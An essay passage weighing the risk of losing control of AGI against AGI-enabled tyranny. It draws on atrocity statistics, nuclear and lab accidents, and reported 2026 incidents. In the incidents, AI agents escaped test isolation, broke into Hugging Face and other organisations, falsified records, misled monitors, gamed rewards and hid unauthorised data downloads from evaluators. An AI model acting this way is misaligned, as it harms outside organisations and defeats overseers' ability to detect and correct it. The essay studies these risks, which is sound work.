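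States also use AI against foreigners. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

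Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. It did not publish the technical evidence that other security researchers needed to check this, and several complained. The Chinese government denied involvement. Anthropic stands to benefit from the attribution, because it sells a product that it recommends for defence against such attacks and has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The attribution is plausible, since Chinese state hackers have broken into many similar targets, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust. Even if it is correct, the campaign was ordinary spying by new means, which is little evidence of whether Beijing would use AGI for mass murder.

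Democracies use AI for surveillance and war too. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an air strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking information. London's police use face recognition to scan crowds for wanted people. Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in 2020 because face-recognition software had matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and the city agreed to restrict how its police use the software.

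A Uyghur in Xinjiang cannot sue the police over a mistaken match by an AI system. Democracies also misuse AI, but courts and newspapers make the misuse easier to discover and stop. These institutions protect foreigners in a war much less than they protect citizens at home, which fits the older record in Indonesia and British India.

### From atrocities to a rate

Althaus and colleagues asked what share of atrocities fanatics had caused. To predict what a malicious state would do with AGI, we need to ask instead what share of ideological states committed atrocities. That share could be small even if fanatics had committed every atrocity in history. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino has pointed out that most communist governments did not carry out mass killings, although a few killed more people than almost anyone else.

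Here are two rough counts of regimes that deliberately killed more than a million people.

| Regimes counted | Total | Killed over a million on purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen communist states, Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan, Iran since 1979 and Taliban Afghanistan | 21 | 5 (the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Nazi Germany, Japan) | 24% |
| Powerful ideological regimes only, with the Soviet Union and China split at the deaths of Stalin and Mao | 7 | 4 (Stalin's, Mao's, Hitler's, Japan's) | 57% |

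The first count probably gives too low a figure for a state with AGI, because it includes countries such as Bulgaria and East Germany, which Moscow dominated and which never had the chance to conquer anyone. The second is closer to the situation of a state with AGI, but it has only seven cases, so reclassifying one changes the answer. If we blamed the Soviet Union for a million deliberate deaths in Afghanistan, the share would rise from 57 to 71 per cent. The million-death threshold also makes small countries look better, since a regime that rules three million people can hardly reach it at home.

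Anderton and Brauer (2020), in *Appendix A to Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, list several better datasets of violence against civilians. These cover many countries, so a researcher could use them to compare regimes that killed with regimes that didn't. The results would still depend on the definitions used. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2003), for example, counts any incident with at least 1,000 deaths and includes colonial killings and famines that governments could have relieved but chose to neglect. The paper describes its statistical results as correlations that do not establish causes.

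The regimes in these counts also differ from the states that might build AGI. Althaus and colleagues regard only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule, and together these produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output. They describe China's current government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and guess that only 5 to 25 per cent of Communist Party members are true believers. China since Mao is one of the three powerful regimes in the second count that did not kill a million people. However, governments can change quickly. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust.

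If a malicious state controlled AGI and no rival could deter it, the chance that it would deliberately kill more than a million people might reasonably be 20 to 70 per cent. The low end fits a cautious party bureaucracy that mainly wants to stay in power, and the high end fits a fanatical movement or a ruler like Stalin. The history may overstate the danger because many of the cases come from one violent period, or understate it because all of those regimes needed human helpers.

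This range covers only mass killing. If permanent tyranny is itself a catastrophe, a malicious state that keeps control will almost certainly cause one, even if it kills very few people.

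## What carelessness has done

A developer with ordinary aims causes a catastrophe only by failing at something it is trying to get right. Nobody has yet lost control of AGI, so the nearest evidence is how often capable organisations have had accidents with other dangerous technologies. Some direct evidence also comes from 2026, when several AI companies lost track of their own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions).

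### Accidents and near misses

| Case | Likely cause | Toll | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza outbreak, 1977 | Disputed, but probably a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident | About 700,000 deaths | Nobody has released records that would settle the question |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Staff at a military laboratory ran machinery without an air filter | At least 66 deaths | The Soviet government blamed infected meat for 13 years |
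| Chernobyl, 1986 | A flawed reactor, and operators who did not know about the flaw | About 30 deaths within months, and thousands more expected from cancer | Moscow hid the accident for nearly three days and the flaw for much longer |
| Nuclear near misses since 1950 | Plane crashes, faulty parts and false alarms | No nuclear explosions | Governments kept many of them secret for decades |

The 1977 influenza strain was nearly identical to one that had disappeared around 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so most virologists think this one had been kept in a freezer since then. The World Health Organization consulted Soviet and Chinese laboratories and concluded that an escape from one of them was unlikely. But a Chinese virologist, Chi-Ming Chu, later told an American colleague that the outbreak had come from vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits. If he was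 right, trials meant to help prevent an epidemic caused one that killed far more people than the other accidents in the table combined.

According to Ken Alibek, a defector who had helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, a worker at Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter and left a note about it. His supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, so the next shift switched the machines on. Alibek heard this second-hand. The laboratory's work broke a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed, and the government could not admit the leak without admitting the violation. The KGB confiscated hospital records. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and an American team later showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

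During a safety test, Chernobyl's operators let the power fall too low, disabled protective systems and withdrew nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction. Because of a design flaw, putting the rods back in sped it up at first. Engineers had noticed this effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but the designers neglected the danger. Nobody made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood it, so they ran the test unaware of it.

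The near misses are hard to compare with the other cases because nothing irreversible happened. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one from exploding. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

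These cases are famous because something went wrong. To estimate how often capable organisations fail, we also have to count the times when nothing happened. The world's civil nuclear reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and five have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan. That is one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, or one every nine years or so with about 440 reactors running. The crew died on 2 of the space shuttle's 135 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the first loss, found that NASA's managers had put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

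### Can discipline prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought the remedies for these two problems conflict, because operators need freedom to improvise when faults surprise them but must follow a central plan exactly when a process moves fast. Extra safety devices may help less than engineers expect, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

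Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do better than this, which they called high-reliability organisations. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a Californian nuclear plant. They found leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of studying small errors. On a carrier's flight deck, even a very junior sailor can stop a landing if he sees something wrong.

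The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He picked a case that should favour the Berkeley group, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and they had never set off a nuclear weapon by mistake. If Sagan found that near misses were frequent even there, and that the armed forces had learned little from them, Perrow's theory would look stronger.

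During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the takeoff signal instead. Pilots were already in fighters armed with nuclear weapons when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American radar base at Thule, in Greenland. As a precaution against misunderstanding, the Air Force kept a bomber circling there so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if it went silent. This precaution created a new way to start a war by accident. If the plane had hit the base, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would in a Soviet attack.

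Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that officers had career reasons to hide mistakes or blame individuals for them, which made it hard for the organisation to learn. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never promised freedom from accidents, and that the two theories were complementary. A fair objection to Sagan's reading of the near misses is that a system with several layers of protection should produce many partial failures and no disasters, which is what happened. With no accidental explosions to study, nobody can tell how much of this was design and how much was luck, but Sagan did show that a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

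AI development seems unlikely to achieve high reliability. Aircraft carrier crews work with equipment that changes slowly and repeat the same operations thousands of times. An AI company replaces its most important system every few months, and nobody fully understands how the new one works.

### Does secrecy cause accidents?

Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl might suggest that state projects are more accident-prone than private ones. Secrecy did harm in both cases. Operators at Chernobyl had not been told about a reactor flaw that its designers knew of, and doctors in Sverdlovsk treated anthrax patients without knowing what had infected them.

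Private companies have made the same mistake. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. An engineer at the reactor's supplier urged the company to warn its other customers. It had not done so by 1979, when the same kind of fault led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the Fukushima plant, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant controlled by Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, two years after the company's own auditors had warned of serious hazards at the plant.

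Ownership seems to matter less than whether outsiders can force an organisation to reveal its failures. Airlines in the United States are privately owned, but a government board investigates their crashes and publishes what it finds, and flying has become extremely safe. A dictatorship's weapons laboratory faces no comparable outside scrutiny. Nobody can work out a fair accident rate for secret projects because some of their accidents are still secret, so the known record probably makes them look safer than they are.

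A state AGI project would probably be secret and therefore somewhat more prone to accidents than a company under inspection. Secrecy would also have some safety benefits, such as making the model harder to steal. But a company can be nearly as secretive as a ministry while it tests a model that nobody outside has seen, and OpenAI's worst incident began with such a model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

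In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them on isolated virtual computers that were meant to have no internet access, and it switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around this isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

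*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the evidence.

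According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI mainly blames the way its models respond to tasks they can't solve. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Agents rarely gave up, and some took up goals suggested by other agents. OpenAI thinks they were mostly looking for answers to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had got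 it. The break-in did not improve their scores.

The isolation failed partly because of a measure meant to strengthen it. OpenAI had given agents an internal store of software packages so that they would not have to fetch packages from the internet. The agents used the store to exchange messages and to get out of the isolated environment. Thule showed the same problem, which fits Perrow's account of how safety measures can cause accidents.

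**What OpenAI knew.** In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to the same kind of activity and, according to OpenAI, advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity brought down the software store on 4 July, and the company repaired it and restarted its security tests on 7 July. Agents built another message board the next day. The managers in charge of the response had not known about the first one or had not understood what it meant.

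Most of the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, three days after that announcement. It connected the activity with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day.

**Later discoveries.** OpenAI then searched its records for similar events. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the review covered about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, of material. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a list of 19 incidents, most of which took place in May or June but were discovered months later. In one, an agent found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for a task. In another,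 an agent assigned to find public information entered an organisation's internal system, made changes there and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, and did not mention any of this to the people evaluating it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits that readers never saw. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) adds that the agents sent Wikimedia's sites millions of requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May.

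### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in 6 of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing firm, Irregular, had provided machines connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

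Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, informed its testing partner and the organisations it could reach from the 27th, and told the public on the 30th. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

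Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew much of this in a later assessment. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. They also found that the research model may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. They now attribute the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

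In August, after a report by the news site The Information, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test and changed something there. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that Irregular had again left the model connected to the internet by mistake. Google also attributed its incident to a badly configured test environment. Meta and Anthropic are competitors, but they depended on the same supplier, whose mistakes affected both. Safety plans that count on several independent developers can fail if the developers are less independent than they look.

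### Ignorance, neglect or pressure

OpenAI's incident began as ignorance and became neglect. In early May nobody had much reason to expect agents on separate tasks to start cooperating. By the end of June the company had evidence that they were cooperating, but it let the tests continue. No single person seems to have had all the information, but an organisation still neglects a danger when it fails to pass a warning to the people who could act on it. The designers of Chernobyl's reactor failed in much the same way.

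The immediate cause of Anthropic's incidents was that it did not know its test machines were connected to the internet. Its failure to check was closer to neglect than to ignorance, because it was testing how well its models could break into computers and relied largely on one untested barrier. By their own accounts, the same is true of Meta and Google, though they have explained much less.

Competitive pressure is harder to establish, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. By the spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and some rewarded cheating. In February it had discarded three days of training after seeing a model learn to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. The company therefore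 knew about the underlying weakness and worked hard on it, but overlooked the tests run by outsiders. It does not say that rivals made it hurry, though it wants an industry-wide agreement to prevent a race to the bottom.

To see how much faulty training matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go nearly as far. This supports OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking rules without being noticed. Simulated attacks are weaker evidence than real ones, but both companies found the same problem independently.

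Courts may eventually rule on who was careless. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) reports two lawsuits against OpenAI, one from a non-profit group and one from Florida's attorney general, who wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety limits approved by an outsider. David Robinson, one of OpenAI's safety chiefs, recently resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* criticising the company's approach to safety testing.

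### The pauses

Both companies stopped work they wanted to do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, locked away its weights and paused part of the training of its newest models. It now requires automatic monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning during any training or test in which they use tools. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would have had much less freedom to let the test continue.

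Anthropic paused its security tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training on unreleased models. It has since asked outside testers to check that their machines are isolated before each test and to tell models plainly which systems they may attack.

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again. Asked about such fears, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

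OpenAI's pause in training frontier models lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found several ways out, which it then closed. It resumed training on 1 October with tighter limits on internet access. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about the results.

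These pauses are evidence that developers can correct themselves. They cost money and delayed products, and OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at about this time. But in each case the company acted after an incident, and outsiders still have to take some of the repairs on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

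### From these incidents to AGI

People who find the incidents reassuring can point out that nobody is known to have died and that the companies could still switch the agents off. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned exercise. In OpenAI's tests, its model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Newer Claude models also do better than Mythos 5, though their rate of harmful actions is still high. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two later models.

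On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last we get. The investigators' own findings give some support to this fear. The agents studied ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors into treating the targets as simulated. A more capable system might falsify records and mislead monitors well enough that nobody finds out in time.

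The developers did worst at detecting these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days when OpenAI first noticed something that led it to the cause, and Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. These delays did limited damage because the agents had limited abilities and were not trying to survive. The same delays could be fatal with an AGI that was trying to escape its developer's control.

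Learning from accidents has made reactors and airliners safer because people survived the accidents, found out about them, and kept using machines similar enough for the lessons to apply. Even then, people sometimes failed to learn. Investigators of the Columbia space shuttle disaster in 2003 found many of the organisational faults that had contributed to the Challenger disaster in 1986. A loss of control over AGI might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Earlier, smaller failures would help only if they resembled the dangerous one, and a system that behaves well while it is weak may behave differently once it can no longer be stopped.

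The failure rate depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's first review found one break-in for every 23,500 test runs, but all four companies had at least one incident. The rate per company is more relevant to AGI, because a single escape could be disastrous and a developer would run its system a huge number of times. On this evidence, a developer building AGI within the next several years will almost certainly have a serious containment failure along the way.

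That does not mean it will lose control for good. All four companies kept control in the sense used here, since they could stop their agents and repair the damage. If a developer has a 30 to 90 per cent chance of keeping control of AGI, it has a 10 to 70 per cent chance of losing it. Neither the older accidents nor the 2026 incidents justify a much narrower range, but they do count against a risk near 10 per cent for a developer that works as these companies did in the first half of 2026. That figure would be easier to defend if developers routinely caught such failures themselves within minutes and let outsiders verify the repairs.

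## How bad each outcome would be

Even if loss of control were three times as likely as tyranny, tyranny would be the greater danger if it were more than three times as bad. Each could take several forms. An AI that escaped control might kill everyone, or leave people alive but with no say in their future, which writers on AI call permanent disempowerment. A malicious state that kept control of its AI might establish a tyranny that never ends. It might also set out to make enormous numbers of people suffer, for revenge or because it holds a doctrine that they deserve it.

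People disagree about how to rank these outcomes partly because they disagree about the facts, such as how long a tyranny would last or what an AI would do with the world. But they may also disagree about values, and could go on doing so even if they knew everything that would happen. Suppose two people both expect a tyranny to make everyone miserable for a thousand years and then collapse, after which humanity flourishes for millions of years. One may think this far better than extinction, while the other thinks nothing could make up for forty generations of misery.

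### Why past tyrannies ended

Caplan told Yudkowsky in 2016 that he found un-nice AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments we already have. Eight years earlier, he had argued in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), that such governments could become much worse. He observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and asked whether this was luck.

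Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after twelve years. Nobody overthrew Stalin or Mao, and Caplan points out that their rule was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Reforms began when conditions were comparatively good, and they came because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives. On this account, the main weakness of these regimes was that the ruler eventually died and somebody less committed took over.

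Contact with freer countries made this more likely, because senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea does, but it then learns little from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can remove it at little risk. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian world government would be much more stable, since it would have no freer countries to tempt its officials and no rivals to fear. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that one would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. These figures are guesses, but they show how much he thought independent countries reduce the risk of a lasting tyranny.

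### How AGI could keep a regime in power

Lock-in means making a political order or a set of values so stable that nobody can later change it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make lock-in technically feasible for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their report, *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), claims that a wide variety of values could be locked in this way, and that AGI of roughly human ability would be enough.

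AGI could preserve a dictator's wishes after his death, because it doesn't age and its owner can keep copies in many places. The dictator could spend years explaining his wishes to an AGI, and later officials could ask it what he would have wanted. Damage to the stored data would matter little, because copies can correct one another. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an error, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it is about 0.001 per cent. Better medicine might also keep the dictator alive, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, although Stalin and Mao ruled until they died.

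Dictators fear their soldiers because soldiers can change sides, and a dictator can't reset a general's opinions to what they were when he was promoted. With an AGI, a regime could run thousands of simulated revolts as tests before giving it weapons, then regularly restore it to the version that passed. The regime could also use freshly restored copies to supervise copies that had been working for longer and might no longer behave as they did in the tests.

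Economic failure would also matter less. AGI could do the work of people who were too hungry or resentful to do it well, and a regime without rivals would not need to keep up with anyone. It might even prefer stagnation, because new inventions and ideas raise questions its founding doctrine doesn't cover. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution afraid of changing its values could halt progress in philosophy.

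Foreign rivals would be the hardest to remove. The claim about millions of years assumes that the regime already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, or that most of the great powers agreed to set it up. From that position, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from becoming a serious threat. But AGI might not put a regime in that position. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan answered that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly on the breakthrough long enough. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power are another reason to expect rivals to survive.

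### Objections to permanence

Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are confident that a regime could preserve information and that a dominant regime could defend itself. They are less sure that AGI systems would keep the same values as they learned more about the world. Holden Karnofsky, who made lock-in part of his case that this may be the most important century in history, lists it among the weakest parts of that case. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

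To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would also need an average risk of collapse of no more than about 1 in 1.4 million per year. Nobody could tell from a few decades of success whether its risk was that low. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that a regime could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become more secure. It would still have to survive the early years, when its AGI was new and its rulers were inexperienced. A living ruler could also change his mind, unless he had built a system that would no longer obey him if he did.

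Other powers may well have AGI too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast from the website Metaculus that gives a 74 per cent chance that transformative AI will leave power divided among several actors. That division would protect the rest of the world better than it would protect the tyranny's own citizens. If AGI makes defence easier, a dictatorship could use it to deter foreign intervention, as North Korea now does with nuclear weapons, and could rule its own country permanently even if it never controlled the world.

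If a malicious state controlled AGI, the chance that its rule would last many thousands of years might reasonably be 5 to 50 per cent. This range is a judgement, and the high end makes sense only if the state could dominate its rivals or protect itself from them.

### Would a human takeover be worse?

An AI might take over the world on its own, or a person or small group might do so with an AI's help. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse, though he calls the piece a rough research note. Most people would probably prefer a human takeover.

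Davidson first compares an average AI with an average person. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still sometimes benefit from both. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI and monitor it much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson finds current models kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

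But an AI that took over the world would be atypical, probably because its training had failed. We know much less about what a failed AI might want than about what people want. So even if the average AI had better values than the average person, an AI that seized power could have worse values than a person who did. Suppose the values of 90 out of 100 possible AIs score 8 out of 10 and those of the other 10 score 0, while the values of 90 out of 100 people score 5 and those of the other 10 score 2. The average AI scores 7.2 and the average person 4.7. But if only the worst ten of each would seize power, an AI that took over would score 0 and a person who did would score 2.

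Davidson thinks the real reversal would be weaker than this. In his view, whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts correction and respects the law, and only partly on what it ultimately wants. Training might make an AI kind but not obedient, so some of the AIs worth 8 points might take over too. He also expects AIs to care about things people can recognise, because AIs and people learn many of the same concepts.

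People who seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, a combination that psychologists call the dark triad. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He adds that an AI able to take over would make fewer catastrophic blunders than a human ruler, though a ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too.

Davidson's claim about the average AI is the weakest step in his argument, and he admits it may be too optimistic. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks such as programming, which reward results rather than kindness. An AI shaped mostly by such training might use the future for something with almost no value to people. This worry has become more serious since he wrote, because OpenAI and Anthropic both found in 2026 that some of their training had rewarded bad behaviour.

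Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One argued that good behaviour in training reveals little about an AI's values, because a capable AI with almost any goal would behave well until it had a chance to take over. Another pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the measuring rulers in the pictures instead. People could understand that mistake once they found it, but the goals of a far more complex system might make no sense to us.

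The same reader thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a malicious state to cause extinction. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. So even a bad ruler would probably keep some people alive and preserve some of what they value, and those people's descendants might one day be free. Someone else replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed other people's help, but a Hitler who didn't need it might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity and use AIs for company.

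Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over might differ only slightly from what its developer intended and share many of our values. If it is hard, the AI's aims might have almost nothing in common with ours, and rule by most human tyrants would be better.

### Punishment without limit

A fanatic with AGI could be worse than a merely selfish ruler. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself, a view called retributivism. Most of them want to punish only a few people, and only for a limited time. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism can remove both limits, because a fanatic may consider everyone who disagrees with him wicked and no punishment too severe. Torture has always had to stop when the victim died, but a regime with advanced AI might be able to continue it indefinitely using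 few resources.

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to see how many people might want this, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They counted only those who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever. This group made up 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

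The survey is weak evidence of what anyone would do. The samples were not representative, many people gave inconsistent answers, and agreeing with a statement about hell had no consequences for them. Althaus and colleagues say that no serious theologian they know of has proposed building a hell, and that most believers would probably consider the idea blasphemous. But support for creating hell was somewhat higher among people who scored higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and among those with more fanatical views. This matters because sadists and fanatics are the people we should worry about most if they gain power.

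A ruler might become more moderate once he had won. Davidson points out that many bad people do harm for practical reasons, and a world leader with unlimited wealth would have fewer such reasons. Caplan observes that totalitarian leaders tend to come to care less about remaking human nature and more about keeping control. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser could also discover that his doctrine was false.

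Althaus and colleagues doubt that a fanatic would want to find out whether his beliefs are wrong. He might ask his AGI to defend his faith rather than test it. Even an AGI that tried to serve his deeper wishes might decide to spare him the pain of learning that his life's work was a series of atrocities. Officials might also compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and naming new enemies, as they did in Mao's Cultural Revolution.

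Past regimes became milder mostly because new people took over. Stalin and Mao, for example, were both still persecuting people when they died. A regime that used AGI to avoid any change of leader would lose its best chance of reform. Unlimited punishment still seems unlikely even under a malicious state, since most tyrants have wanted obedience more than they wanted anyone to suffer forever.

### The severity ratio

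Let *k* be the badness of tyranny divided by the badness of loss of control, so if *k* is 10, tyranny is ten times as bad. The badness of tyranny is an average over everything a malicious state in control of AGI might do, from ordinary one-party rule to unlimited punishment, weighted by probability.

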